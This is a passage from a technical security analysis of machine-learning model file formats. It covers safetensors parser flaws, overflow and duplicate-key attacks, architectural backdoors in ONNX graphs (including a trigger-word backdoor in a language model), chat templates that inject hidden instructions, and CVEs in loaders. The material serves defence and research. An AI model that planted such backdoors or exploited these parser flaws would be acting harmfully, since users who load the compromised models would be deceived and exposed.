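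A strict parser also rejects some harmless files that lenient parsers load, and users may then switch to a lenient one. Hugging Face ran into this problem after the 2023 audit of safetensors.

### The 2023 audit of safetensors

Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned Trail of Bits to audit safetensors before making it their default format. Two consultants examined the library's source code from 20 to 24 March 2023. Dahlgren and colleagues reported ten findings and reviewed Hugging Face's fixes on 26 April.

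| Finding | Severity | Hugging Face's response |
|---|---|---|
| The parser accepts data after the last tensor | Medium | Parser now rejects it |
| The calculation of tensor sizes can overflow | Medium | Overflow checks |
| The format allows tensors of size zero | Informational | Fix reverted |
| A function for reading part of a tensor ignores the tensor's shape | Low | New check |
| The library has too few tests with hostile files | Medium | More tests |
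| Malformed JSON could crash the program when it writes a file | Informational | Unsafe call removed |
| JSON's vague rules can cause parser differentials | Low | Better documentation |
| The script that converts PyTorch files can run malicious code | Undetermined | Warning and confirmation prompt |
| The Python package doesn't pin the versions of its dependencies | Low | Pinned versions |
| The parser accepts infinite and undefined numbers | Informational | Documentation |

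None of the findings was high-severity. The auditors rated the library's memory safety and error handling strong, but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation weak. They counted nine findings as resolved, but for three of these Hugging Face added documentation or a warning and left the risky behavior in place.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* emphasises that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution, while the audit report refers to "significant flaws". Both descriptions are fair, because the flaws let an attacker confuse or crash a program but not take it over. The audit lasted one week, and the auditors warn that their list of flaws may be incomplete.

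The appended-data flaw arose because the parser checked that each tensor started where the previous one ended, but didn't compare the end of the last tensor with the size of the file. It therefore accepted files that were too long, which allowed the four polyglots described earlier. It also accepted files that were too short, and the program then crashed when it tried to read the missing data. To illustrate the first problem, the auditors made their report a polyglot. It opens as a PDF, and a ZIP program can extract the four sample files from it.

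#### Duplicate names

The JSON standard doesn't specify how parsers should handle duplicate keys, which in a safetensors header are duplicate tensor names. Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last entry, while buger/jsonparser, a popular Go parser, keeps the first. Duplicate names were a realistic source of parser differentials in 2023, since an independent Python parser for safetensors already accepted them without a warning.

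Version 0.7.0 of the reference parser appears to accept files with duplicate keys, which the specification forbids. Dahlgren and colleagues wrote that the parser was safe because serde, the Rust library it uses for JSON, rejects duplicate keys, but serde doesn't always do so. A thread on a Rust forum, *Serde with multiple of the same key*, shows serde passing both entries to the program's own data type, which determines how they are handled. In *tensor.rs*, the parser's source code, that type is Rust's standard HashMap, which keeps the last entry by default. The code doesn't check for duplicates first, and none of its tests contain any.

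Python programmers can detect duplicate keys in JSON with the `object_pairs_hook` option, which gives the program every key-value pair before Python discards any. *Handling duplicate keys in JSON* discusses this option.

#### Tensors of size zero

A tensor with the shape [2, 0] has two rows but no elements, so it takes up no space in the data area. The auditors advised Hugging Face to reject such tensors because the specification didn't mention them. Hugging Face did so, then found that PyTorch and other libraries produce them in normal use, and reverted the change. The specification now explicitly allows them, which removes the ambiguity for other parsers.

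01data-ai's *ProtectAI / Huntr PoC Repository Index*, one person's list of bug-bounty submissions, includes a claim that a zero-size tensor can reuse another tensor's offset. The source code allows this, but it looks harmless because the empty tensor has no bytes to overlap.

The order of the dimensions can determine whether a parser accepts a shape. The reference parser multiplies them from left to right and stops at the first overflow. It rejects [2^63, 4, 0], because 2^63 × 4 needs more than 64 bits, but accepts [0, 2^63, 4], because the product is zero from the start. A parser written in Python, whose integers can grow without limit, accepts both. Setting a maximum for each dimension would remove this difference without affecting the empty tensors that real models contain.

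### The current specification

Hugging Face's current description of the format is about a page long and covers the header's contents as well as the layout and ban on gaps described earlier. Each tensor's entry gives its name, number type, shape, and start and end offsets. An optional entry called `__metadata__` may contain notes, but only as text. The tensors' numbers are little-endian and stored row by row (row-major order). Single numbers, empty tensors, and infinite or undefined values are valid.

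This is strict by the standards of model formats, but according to the description, the valid forms of JSON are implicitly those that serde_json, serde's JSON component, accepts. A programmer writing an independent implementation would have to study that library to learn what to accept, and an update to it could change the format without anyone editing the specification.

The reference parser is looser than the written rules in several places. The rules allow only spaces after the JSON, but one of the parser's tests requires it to accept tabs and line breaks too. The parser also seems to ignore unknown fields in a tensor's entry, since serde does so by default. An attacker could use such a field to hide data in the header.

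In June 2026, leaving the check for an opening "{" inactive became a deliberate choice, though it had earlier looked like an oversight. GitHub's *Update safetensors requirement from ~=0.7.0 to ~=0.8.0* (2026) reproduces the release notes for version 0.8.0, according to which the parser is now "explicitly lenient" about spaces before the JSON. The maintainers want to be able to align files with the operating system's memory pages later. That aim is sensible, but the written rule still forbids leading spaces, so a validator that follows it may one day reject files from the official library.

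Programmers who write their own parsers may follow the reference parser's code instead of the specification. OCaml's *package nx*, which contains a safetensors parser, defines an error for a wrong first character but marks it "reserved for future parity". Copying the reference parser this way keeps the two parsers compatible but also spreads any mistakes.

### A validator for a small file

A safetensors file with two tensors is enough to show how the checks work together. Tensor "a" contains 32-bit numbers (F32) in the shape [2, 3], and tensor "b" contains four 16-bit numbers (F16). The header is:

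```
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},"b":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}
```

The data offsets count from the start of the data area, and each end offset is one past the tensor's last byte. The header length, N, is 112 bytes. With the eight-byte length field in front and 32 bytes of tensor data behind, the file must have 8 + 112 + 32 = 152 bytes. A strict validator takes six steps:

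1. It gets the file's size, 152 bytes, and confirms that there is room for the eight-byte length field.
2. It reads N = 112 and confirms that this is below the limit and that the header ends within the file.
3. It parses the header as JSON, rejecting duplicate names, unknown fields and unknown number types.
4. It calculates the size of each tensor. Tensor "a" needs 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes and "b" needs 4 × 2 = 8, which match their offsets.
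5. It sorts the tensors by offset and confirms that "a" starts at 0 and "b" starts at 24, where "a" ends.
6. It adds 8, N and the end of the last tensor, and confirms that the total equals the file's size.

Only then does it give the tensors to the rest of the program. An attacker could try to break the file in four ways.

The simplest way to tamper with the file is to append a 500-byte ZIP archive. This increases its size from 152 to 652 bytes, so validation fails at step 6. The audited version of safetensors did not have this step.

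The attacker can also make the tensors overlap by changing the offsets of "b" to [16, 24] and deleting the last eight bytes. The file then has 144 bytes, which equals 8 + 112 + 24, so step 6 passes, but step 5 fails because "b" starts at 16 instead of 24. Without step 5, an attacker could list thousands of large tensors that share the same bytes, and a small file could fill the victim's memory.

In the third attack, the header lists "b" twice with the same shape and offsets, first as F16 and then as BF16, another 16-bit number type. N grows to 168 and the file to 208 bytes. Whichever entry a parser keeps, the sizes and offsets are correct, so steps 4 to 6 pass. But the bytes 00 3C mean 1.0 in F16 and 0.0078125 in BF16, so parsers that keep different entries load different weights. Only the duplicate check in step 3 catches this. Requiring full coverage limits the attack, because the entries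 each parser keeps must fill the data area. The attacker can't add a second set of weights under the same names, but can still change number types or swap two tensors of equal size.

The fourth attack uses overflow. The attacker gives "a" the shape [4294967296, 4294967296], which is 2^32 by 2^32, and the offsets [0, 0]. Tensor "b" moves to [0, 8]. With one space of padding, the header has 128 bytes and the file has 144. The number of elements in "a" is

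2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64,

which needs 65 bits. In 64-bit arithmetic the result wraps to zero. Zero elements take zero bytes, which matches the offsets, and every other check passes too. The program now has a tensor with about 18 quintillion elements and no data. In Rust, an attempt to read one of them normally stops the program. In C or C++, it may read or overwrite other parts of memory.

To prevent this, the validator must check each multiplication before using the result. For unsigned 64-bit integers, x × y fits only if x is no greater than (2^64 − 1) / y, rounded down. Here that limit is 4,294,967,295, one less than x, so the validator rejects the file. It must also check the multiplication by the size of each number. One test in *tensor.rs* uses a shape of [2, 9223372036854775807], whose element count just fits in 64 bits but whose size in bytes does not. Ordinary Python integers don't overflow,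 but integers in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, do.

### What full coverage cannot prevent

A file can pass all six steps and still contain an archive inside a tensor, as described earlier. Even the small file above has enough room, because it holds 32 bytes of tensor data and an empty ZIP archive is just a 22-byte end record. If the file's last 22 bytes are an end record, many ZIP readers will open it as an empty archive. In a real model, a single tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 33.5 megabytes, more than enough for a second, smaller model.

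Rejecting infinite and undefined numbers would catch some of these files. In F16, a number is infinite or undefined if all five bits of its exponent are ones. Compressed data looks nearly random, so about one number in 32 would be infinite or undefined, whereas trained weights should contain no such numbers. But an attacker can avoid this check by using a tensor of 8-bit integers, where every byte is a valid number.

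Comparing the file with the expected architecture, as mentioned earlier, is a stronger check, especially if it covers every tensor's name, shape and number type. The attacker then has to overwrite real weights, which may visibly damage the model. The list of expected tensors has to come from a source the attacker can't alter.

An experiment with HDF5, the format of older Keras files, supports this approach. An HDF5 file is organised like a set of folders containing arrays, and users may add whatever they like. *Decoding HDF5* describes how researchers inserted a Python script as an extra array at the top level of a model file. The TensorFlow 2 framework loaded the file without reporting a problem, and the model behaved as before. The researchers then compared the structure of five altered files with the structure that TensorFlow normally produces, and detected the extra array in every one.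 This was an easy test, because they had made all five files themselves and always hidden the array in the same place. They also note that the method doesn't check whether the weights are correct.

Loading the model and saving it again removed the extra array, because TensorFlow had never read that array into memory. Saving a fresh copy is therefore a useful way to remove data the loader ignores. It doesn't remove data hidden inside a real tensor, and the program still has to load the suspicious file once.

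The other defence, described earlier, is a ZIP reader that requires every archive to start at offset zero. A company can choose such a reader for its own servers.

### JSON or a binary header

Dahlgren and colleagues recommended dropping JSON from the next version of safetensors. JSON parsers have differed over duplicate keys, Unicode escapes, large numbers and infinite values. JSON can also express the same number in several ways, such as 24, 24.0 and 2.4e1, and a parser may accept only some of them as an offset.

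The auditors proposed a binary header described in Kaitai Struct, a language for specifying file layouts. Kaitai Struct generates parsers in many programming languages from one description, so programmers would no longer have to interpret the specification separately. A field that always takes eight bytes also allows only one way to write each value. The description would still have to include rules such as the ban on overlaps, or each programmer would have to add them by hand.

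Hugging Face's format description calls the choice of JSON "pretty arbitrary" but gives two reasons for it: people can read the header, and parsing it takes far less time than loading the tensors. Almost every programming language also has a JSON parser, so it is easy to write a tool that lists a model's tensors. By 2026, the huge number of existing files and programs was an even stronger reason to keep JSON. In their announcement of the move to the PyTorch Foundation, the maintainers describe the JSON header as part of an "intentionally simple" design.

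The audit's findings suggest that a binary header would have helped less than the auditors hoped. Only two of the ten findings concern JSON, and the appended data, the overflow and the zero-size tensors would have caused the same problems in a binary format.

GGUF has a binary header, and its parsers have had serious flaws. In early 2024, the security group Cisco Talos reported five memory errors in llama.cpp's GGUF parser. In one of them, CVE-2024-23605, the parser multiplied the unchecked metadata count described earlier by the size of an entry. If an entry took 64 bytes, a count of 2^58 + 1 would give 2^64 + 64 bytes, which wraps to 64. The parser would reserve room for one entry and then write the second past the end. The developers added limits on the counts.

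The llama.cpp developers had to fix similar mistakes later. CVE-2025-53630 was an overflow in the sum of the tensor sizes, and the fix added a check to that sum. CVE-2026-27940 was another overflow in the same function, which the previous fix had missed. Unchecked arithmetic caused the mistakes in both formats. It could crash a program in safetensors, but in llama.cpp, which is written in C and C++, it could corrupt memory.

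A binary format can also have parser differentials. 01data-ai claims that GGUF's Python parser treats the counts in the header as unsigned numbers, while another parser treats them as signed. If so, one parser would read eight bytes of FF as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and the other would read them as −1. 01data-ai also claims that the Python parser accepts overlapping tensors. Neither claim has been publicly confirmed, but a complete specification and a shared set of tests should catch both kinds of mistake.

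HDF5 is also binary, and its flexibility requires a huge library. Hugging Face compares about 210,000 lines of code for HDF5 with about 400 for safetensors. The safetensors figure leaves out the JSON library and is out of date, since *tensor.rs* alone now has almost 900 lines before its tests, but the difference is still very large. *Decoding HDF5* lists four vulnerabilities from 2016 that an attacker could use to run code because the HDF5 library failed to check the limits of its arrays.

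For a new format, a small binary header with a machine-readable specification is probably the better choice. For safetensors, the benefit of switching doesn't seem large enough to justify breaking every existing parser. The maintainers could instead define a narrow form of JSON for the header, with plain whole numbers, no escapes in tensor names and a fixed order of entries. A validator could enforce this by parsing the header, writing it out again in that form and comparing the result with the original byte for byte. Existing parsers could read the new files, but many older files would need a new header to pass the strict check.

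### Testing whether parsers agree

A written rule has little effect if nobody tests it. At the time of the audit, the safetensors tests ran more than 87 percent of the lines in the Rust library, but very few tests used invalid files. The auditors therefore considered the library's behavior on hostile input largely untested.

One remedy is a shared collection of test files with the correct result for each. It should contain valid files, with the tensors a parser should load, and invalid files that each break one rule. The four broken versions of the small file above would be a good start. Dahlgren et al. recommended such a collection so that developers could check independent parsers against the reference parser. You et al. published sample archives for their 14 types of ZIP disagreement and ready-to-run copies of the 50 parsers.

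Test files cover only the cases somebody has thought of. In property testing, the programmer states a rule that should always hold, and a tool tries random inputs to find a counterexample. The auditors generated random sets of tensors, saved them, loaded them again and checked whether the result was identical. Their Python version of this test supported the finding about zero-size tensors. *tensor.rs* now includes a similar test, but it generates only valid, non-empty tensors, so it can show that the parser loads valid files correctly but not that it rejects invalid ones.

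Fuzzing goes further by feeding a parser very many malformed files and watching for crashes. It works well for finding memory errors like those in llama.cpp. But a parser that loads the wrong weights usually doesn't crash, so finding parser differentials requires differential fuzzing, which gives the same file to several parsers and compares what they do. *ZipDiff*, a differential fuzzer written by You and colleagues, is available on GitHub.

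The comparison has to include the parsers' output. Earlier tools of this general type compared only exit codes, the numbers that programs return to report success or failure. Kallus and Smith (2023), in *dippy_gram*, also compared output and found numerous bugs in Python programs that parse web addresses. For model files, a fuzzer should compare the name, number type, shape and contents of every tensor. Comparing exit codes would miss a case where one parser reads the same bytes as F16 and the other as BF16, because both report success.

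## Storing weights apart from the architecture

A validator can account for every byte of a safetensors file because the file contains only tensors and a list of their positions. A file that also stores the architecture has to describe calculations, so a parser can read everything correctly and still produce a harmful model. Leaving the architecture out avoids this, but the user must then get the architecture from somewhere else.

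Digregorio and colleagues classified only formats that the frameworks' documentation recommends, so they did not cover safetensors or GGUF. But both are easy to place in their scheme.

| Format | Architecture in the file | Representation | Where the architecture comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, weights_only off | Up to the whole model object | Code-based | The file |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | None | Code-based, with a restricted reader | The user's program |
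| safetensors | None | Data-based | The user's program |
| GGUF | A name and settings | Data-based | The program that runs the model |
| ONNX | Full graph of operators | Data-based | The file |
| .keras | Description of every layer | Data-based, apart from code in Lambda layers | The file |

PyTorch has two rows because torch.load has a setting, weights_only, that limits what a pickle can create. Even with the setting off, the file may be incomplete, because pickle stores only the name of any new class a developer wrote for the model. The user also needs the source code for that class.

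### The case for separation

A program can load weights by copying numbers into memory, but to load an architecture it has to build working objects from a description, which takes an interpreter of some kind even if the description is plain JSON. In a .keras file, config.json names the Python module and class of each layer. Before version 3.9, Keras imported whatever the file named and checked very little. Digregorio and colleagues listed a standard Python function for running operating-system commands as if it were a layer, and Keras called it during loading even with safe_mode on (CVE-2025-1550). Keras 3.9 restricted imports to a list of trusted modules, mostly its own. The researchers got around this with a model that called an internal Keras function to switch safe_mode off (CVE-2025-9906).

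A file of numbers also has a format simple enough to validate completely. The six steps for a safetensors file cover nearly everything its parser does. A validator for ONNX would need the rules for every operator, including how many inputs it takes and which shapes fit together. Even then, it could confirm only that the graph is well formed, not that it performs the calculation the publisher claims.

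When the architecture is stored apart from the weights, developers can review it as ordinary source code. Most language models released as safetensors files use an architecture defined in a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers. Thousands of models share one definition, so a single careful review covers all of them, and anyone can see later changes in the library's public history. With a self-contained format, every file contains its own copy of the architecture, and reviewers would have to check each one.

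### Backdoors in the computation graph

An attacker who can edit a stored architecture can change a model's behaviour without touching the weights. Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) demonstrated this on ONNX files in *ShadowLogic*. They work for HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner for model files. They first targeted ResNet, a common image classifier, adding a branch to its graph that checks the input for bright red pixels and, if it finds any, replaces the model's answer with "tench", a kind of fish. The altered model labelled a photograph of a German shepherd correctly, but labelled it a tench when a small red square was added in the corner.

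The trigger can also be an object in the scene or a word in the prompt. Wickens and colleagues altered two models without any training. They made YOLO, which locates objects in video, stop reporting people whenever a cup was also in view, and they made Microsoft's small language model Phi-3 answer a certain word with a fixed sentence. A language model produces its answer piece by piece and receives the prompt only at the start, so the added operators stored a marker in the model's short-term memory to keep the backdoor active.

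The general construction is simple. Let f(x) be the original model's output for the input x, let t(x) be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and let c be the output the attacker wants. The altered graph computes

(1 − t(x)) × f(x) + t(x) × c.

Without the trigger, this equals f(x) exactly, so testing the model on ordinary inputs does not reveal the backdoor. Backdoors trained into the weights usually change the output somewhat even when the trigger is absent. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025), from HiddenLayer, compares the two kinds of backdoor on a small model that detects people in camera images. The trigger was again a red square, and the attacker wanted the answer "no person". HiddenLayer then fine-tuned both models, training them further on clean data as a customer might.

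| Model | Correct on ordinary images | Attacker's answer when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Backdoor in the graph | 76.77% | 100% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Backdoor in the weights | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

Fine-tuning seems to have removed the backdoor in the weights completely, although Ring and Divyanshu write only that it more than halved the backdoor's effect. After fine-tuning, the model gave the attacker's answer on 35.68 percent of these images. The original model already did so on 36.16 percent, presumably because it missed people it should have seen. The comparison covers one small model and one rather crude attack on the weights, so it probably makes the graph backdoor look better than it is.

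A backdoor in a model's architecture can survive even when all the weights are replaced. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues discarded a backdoored model's weights and retrained it from random weights on a different dataset. Two backdoors stored in weights vanished, but one in the architecture survived and still reduced the model's accuracy to random guessing when the trigger appeared. It consisted of an extra connection from the input image to a later layer, where common operations such as averaging and multiplication responded strongly to a small checkerboard. A survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), cites another retraining experiment in which an architectural backdoor still succeeded 96.2 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for one in the weights.

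A backdoor in the architecture remains after the weights are replaced. Users of a weights-only format remove it automatically, because they replace the architecture with one from a trusted library.

Graph backdoors can also harm users who didn't send the trigger. Servers often process requests from several users together in a batch to use their hardware efficiently. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, added a few operators to ONNX language models that copy data from one user's position in the batch to another's. An attacker whose request is in the same batch as a victim's can then read or replace the victim's answer. A variant pushes the model to repeat the victim's question before answering, which reveals the question too. It doesn't always work, because it influences the model's calculations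 instead of copying data directly.

The same researchers wrote a program that checks whether any path in a graph carries information from one user's data to another's. If no such path exists, the program can prove that the model keeps the users' data apart. They ran it on models from Hugging Face and found more than 200 that accidentally leaked information between users. The cause was dynamic quantization, a way of compressing numbers during the calculation, which can choose one scale for the whole batch. The program couldn't detect the red-square backdoor, since that affects only the request containing the trigger. But it shows an advantage of storing the architecture as a graph of standard operators, which software can analyse more easily than arbitrary Python code.

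People are not very good at finding these backdoors in Python code either. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, gave 14 machine-learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored version of the source code for two models. The backdoor made up 1 to 1.5 percent of each altered file. During the first 15 minutes, the participants, who did not know about the backdoors, chose the version of each model they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored version of one model and ten chose the backdoored version of the other, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them about the backdoors and gave them five more minutes. One participant found the backdoor in one model, and nobody found the backdoor in the other.

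Fourteen people are too few for a reliable detection rate, and they had only 20 minutes for four files. But Briglia and colleagues also made the task easier by picking out the relevant files, which a real reviewer would have to find in a large repository. The study weakens the case for relying on code review if every user has to read the code alone. It matters less if the user can compare a file with the official library's version, because the comparison immediately shows even a 1 percent change.

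### A restricted reader for pickle

PyTorch's weights_only setting is a compromise between pickle and a true weights format. The file is still a pickle, but PyTorch reads it with a restricted unpickler that creates only tensors and simple types such as numbers, text and lists, and doesn't let the file import other functions. The user has to build the model from its source code before loading the weights into it. The setting lets people keep their existing files, but the unpickler still has to process a language designed for arbitrary objects.

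PyTorch made weights_only the default in version 2.6.0, released in January 2025, after more than two years as an optional setting. Programs that rely on loading whole model objects now have to turn it off explicitly. Three months later, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) reported that a malicious file could run code in version 2.5.1 and earlier, even when users had turned on weights_only because they did not trust the file. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* credits the discovery to Ji'an Zhou, who pointed out that PyTorch's security documentation described the setting as safe.

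The cause seems to have been another loader rather than the restricted unpickler. Older versions of torch.load passed TorchScript archives to a separate loading routine regardless of weights_only. These archives store a model's calculations as well as its weights, so the restriction had no effect on the calculations. Version 2.6.0 raises an error instead. This resembles the Keras flaw in which an old file extension bypassed safe_mode.

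A later flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was in the restricted unpickler itself. According to its advisory, published in early 2026, a crafted file could corrupt memory in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0 even with weights_only on, and might have been able to run code. The restricted unpickler is still a large improvement over ordinary pickle, and people with old PyTorch files should leave it on unless they have a good reason not to. For new releases, safetensors is safer because its parser has far less to restrict.

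### Code and configuration beside the weights

Digregorio and colleagues point out that weights-only formats shift the need for trust from the weights file to the code that supplies the architecture. If that code comes from the same untrusted source as the weights, the user gains little security.

A publisher whose model architecture is not yet in the Transformers library can put Python files defining it in the repository, next to the weights. An entry called `auto_map` in the configuration file specifies which class to load from which file. Transformers loads the class only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, because importing the file runs its code with all the user's permissions. Even if the weights are stored safely in safetensors, this code could give an attacker control of the machine. The setting applies to whatever code the repository contains at the time of loading, so a user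 who has reviewed the code should specify the exact version reviewed to avoid running later changes.

Users who leave the setting off still depend on every program to enforce it. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, failed to do so in several places. Before version 0.11.1, one of its configuration classes ran the code that the auto_map entry pointed to even with trust_remote_code=False (CVE-2025-66448). The entry could point to a second repository, so the one the user inspected could look harmless. Version 0.14.0 fixed another flaw, CVE-2026-22807, which let such code run despite the setting while vLLM was choosing a model class. The timing flaw in Diffusers, where the configuration could change between the check and the load, also bypassed the setting.

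A configuration file can be dangerous even when no code accompanies it. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* reviews YOLOv7, whose software reads the model's architecture from a YAML text file. The software passed the file's entries to eval, a Python function that runs text as code, so anyone who could alter the file could run commands on the user's machine. Trail of Bits proposed writing each architecture as ordinary Python classes and removing the function that interpreted the file. The developers had not responded when the company published its findings in November 2023.

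A configuration file should contain only plain values, and the program should check the architecture's name against a list of architectures it supports. Any instruction to import or evaluate something belongs in reviewed source code.

### The right weights in the wrong calculation

The effect of a model's weights depends on its architecture. Suppose a language model divides a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights among 32 attention heads, which each compare words in their own way. If an attacker changes the number of heads in the configuration to 64, each head gets 64 rows instead of 128. The matrix keeps its size, so in many architectures the weights load without an error and the model produces nonsense. Other settings, such as the function applied between two layers, don't correspond to any tensor. Comparing tensor names and shapes can't detect such changes, so a publisher needs to bind the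 weights to the configuration, for example with a manifest.

A developer can also accidentally pair a model's weights with a different architecture when exporting it. PyTorch's tracing function converts a model to TorchScript by running it once on an example input and recording the operations. If the program chooses between two calculations depending on the input, the recording contains only the one used for the example. For instance, a function might double positive numbers and reverse the sign of negative ones. If it is traced with the input 3, the exported version doubles every number, so it returns −6 for −3 instead of 3.

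The YOLOv7 code contained many such cases. Trail of Bits used PyTorch's automatic trace checker to produce an input for which the original and traced models gave different outputs. An attacker could exploit such a difference by publishing a model that behaves well in Python, where people test it, but misbehaves once a company traces it for deployment. The weights would be the same in both versions. Trail of Bits did not report an attack based on these differences.

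A company should therefore test the exported model it will run by comparing its outputs with those of the original on the same inputs. The inputs should exercise every branch in the original program, or the test can miss a branch that the trace left out. TorchScript also offers scripting, which translates the source code, including its branches, instead of recording one run, but it supports only part of Python.

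### What weights can still hide

A trusted architecture and a strict parser don't guarantee good weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested two older attacks that change only the weights, so the resulting models could be stored in valid safetensors files. In the first, called BadNets, the attacker adds images with a trigger and wrong labels to the training data. The resulting model classified 81.2 percent of ordinary test images correctly, about the same as a clean model, but only 10.1 percent of images with the trigger, which is about the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. In the second, the attacker edits the weights of a finished model by hand. That model classified 77.0 percent of ordinary images and 19.6 percent of images with the trigger correctly.

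Fine-tuning removed the handmade backdoor after one pass through the new data, while the BadNets backdoor faded slowly. Users who run a downloaded model unchanged don't get this accidental protection. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* also cites a proof that an attacker can alter weights so that nobody can feasibly distinguish them from clean ones. No file format can solve this, so the user has to know who made the weights and whether anyone has changed them since.

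Attackers can also hide data in weights. Janus, Bonner and Wickens explain in *Malice in Chains* that the last bits of each number barely affect its value. They calculated that one layer of a small image model has 2,359,296 32-bit numbers. Replacing the last eight bits of each makes room for about 2.4 megabytes of hidden data without a visible loss of accuracy. A ZIP reader can't open an archive stored this way because its bytes are scattered through the tensor, so this method doesn't produce polyglots. The attacker needs another program on the victim's machine to collect the hidden data and run it. With a weights-only format and trusted code, that program has to come from somewhere else.

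### GGUF and ONNX as intermediate designs

A GGUF file names the model's architecture but doesn't define it. The metadata might contain the name "llama" and settings such as the number of layers, and llama.cpp uses its own code for that architecture. If llama.cpp has no code for the named architecture, it won't load the model. An attacker can't add a branch to the calculation, so the graph backdoors described above don't work in GGUF, though wrong settings can still make the model malfunction. The drawback is that someone has to add each new architecture to llama.cpp before anyone can use it.

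The chat template departs from this design. It is written in Jinja, a template language with conditions and loops, so the software that runs the model has to interpret a small program from the file. Until a fix in May 2024, llama-cpp-python, which makes llama.cpp available in Python, ran these templates without a sandbox, so a malicious one could reach Python's internal functions and execute commands (CVE-2024-34359). This is one way a GGUF file can run code when a user queries the model, as JFrog warned.

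A sandbox stops a template from reaching the rest of the machine, but the template still controls what the model reads. It can add hidden instructions to every conversation, or act as a backdoor with a trigger by adding them only to conversations that contain a certain word. A sandbox would not have stopped the GGUF attack of November 2026, which relied on an altered template.

The safest solution is to treat templates as GGUF treats architectures, so that the file names a template and the program supplies the text. llama.cpp originally did something similar by recognising common templates and using built-in code for them, but later added a Jinja interpreter to support more models. Users can still override the file's template with one they have checked. This makes sense for any model from an unfamiliar publisher, since a template is usually short enough to read.

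ONNX can also keep the weights in separate files, an option called external data. Large models need it because Protocol Buffers limits a single file to two gigabytes. For each tensor, the ONNX file gives the path of another file and the offset and length of the data in it. The ONNX file still contains the full graph and can still carry a backdoor. With external data, it also determines which other files the loader opens.

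Janus and colleagues noted in 2024 that ONNX was vulnerable to directory traversal. In this attack, the path to the weights file contains "../", which means the folder above, and so leads outside the model's folder. The loader might then read a password file as if it were a tensor. If the victim offers the model as an online service, the attacker can design the graph to return that tensor as its output.

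The ONNX developers have had to fix this more than once. Version 1.13.0 of their library blocked the original attack (CVE-2022-25882), but researchers found a way around the check that worked in versions up to 1.15.0 (CVE-2024-27318). CVE-2025-51480 affected saving rather than loading, and allowed a model to overwrite files outside its folder. CVE-2026-27489 used a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, so a path that looked harmless in the model led elsewhere.

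A loader can avoid most of this by accepting only a file name with no folders in it and refusing links. It should also check that the offset and length fall within the file, as a safetensors parser does. Naming the weights file in the user's program instead of the model would be simpler still, but would make a graph with many weights files less convenient to use.

### How developers adopted safetensors

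In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) examined how existing projects moved to a weights-only format. From the 996,939 model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2024, they selected the 1,032 that were created before safetensors came out in September 2022 and modified in 2024. The histories of these repositories contained 4,889 changes to model files, of which 418, or 9 percent, added safetensors files. PyTorch's format was the most common in every year they studied.

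Of the 418 additions, 95.7 percent came through Hugging Face's conversion service. Anyone can ask the service to convert any public PyTorch model, and it then sends the repository's owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. The researchers collected 43,596 of these pull requests from across the hub. Owners had accepted 13.9 percent and left 83.5 percent open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7 percent in 2023 to 30.6 percent in 2024.

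Strangers can trigger requests for repositories that nobody maintains, so an open request doesn't necessarily mean that the owner distrusts safetensors. Only 27 requests contained a discussion with at least two comments from people. In those discussions, developers mainly wanted to know whether the converted model still worked, and some reported files that would not load or models that performed worse. One likely cause is tied weights, where two parts of a model share a tensor. Safetensors forbids overlapping tensors, so the file usually contains one copy, and the architecture's code has to connect both parts to it.

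Casey and colleagues also sorted 418 posts, pull requests and discussions from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face by theme (the number of additions is also 418, by coincidence). Many developers asked how to load the files or fix errors. Some mentioned the danger of pickle, but others cared more about speed. One wrote that the point was faster loading more than precaution. This may help security, since a safer format spreads more easily if it has another advantage.

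The sample shows how older projects migrated but provides little evidence about new models, many of which have used safetensors from the start. Of the repositories that added safetensors files, 98.7 percent kept their old PyTorch files, a problem that adoption figures alone would not show. An older program, or one with different settings, may still load the old pickle file. An attacker with access to the repository could alter only that file, and a user who checked the safetensors file would not notice. Once the converted model works, the owner should delete the old file or move it to a separate archive.

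The conversion service was itself vulnerable because it had to load a PyTorch file before it could write a safetensors file, and it used ordinary pickle loading. Janus and colleagues showed that an attacker could use a malicious model to run code on the service and steal the access token of its bot account. The attacker could then send altered models to any repository on the hub in the bot's name. Owners had learned to accept the bot's requests as security improvements, and a request containing a safetensors file with a backdoor in its weights would have looked the same to them.

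## Custom operators or a fixed schema

Some recipients of a model can't supply its architecture. A phone app may have to run models from PyTorch, Keras and scikit-learn without containing any of these libraries, and its maker may want to send out a redesigned model without updating the app. The file then has to include the architecture, and the format's designer must decide which calculations a file can specify. A strict schema limits files to a closed list of operators. Custom operators let anyone extend the list, but their code has to come from outside the file. An ONNX model can use only the standard operators or add custom ones.

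### How ONNX defines an operator

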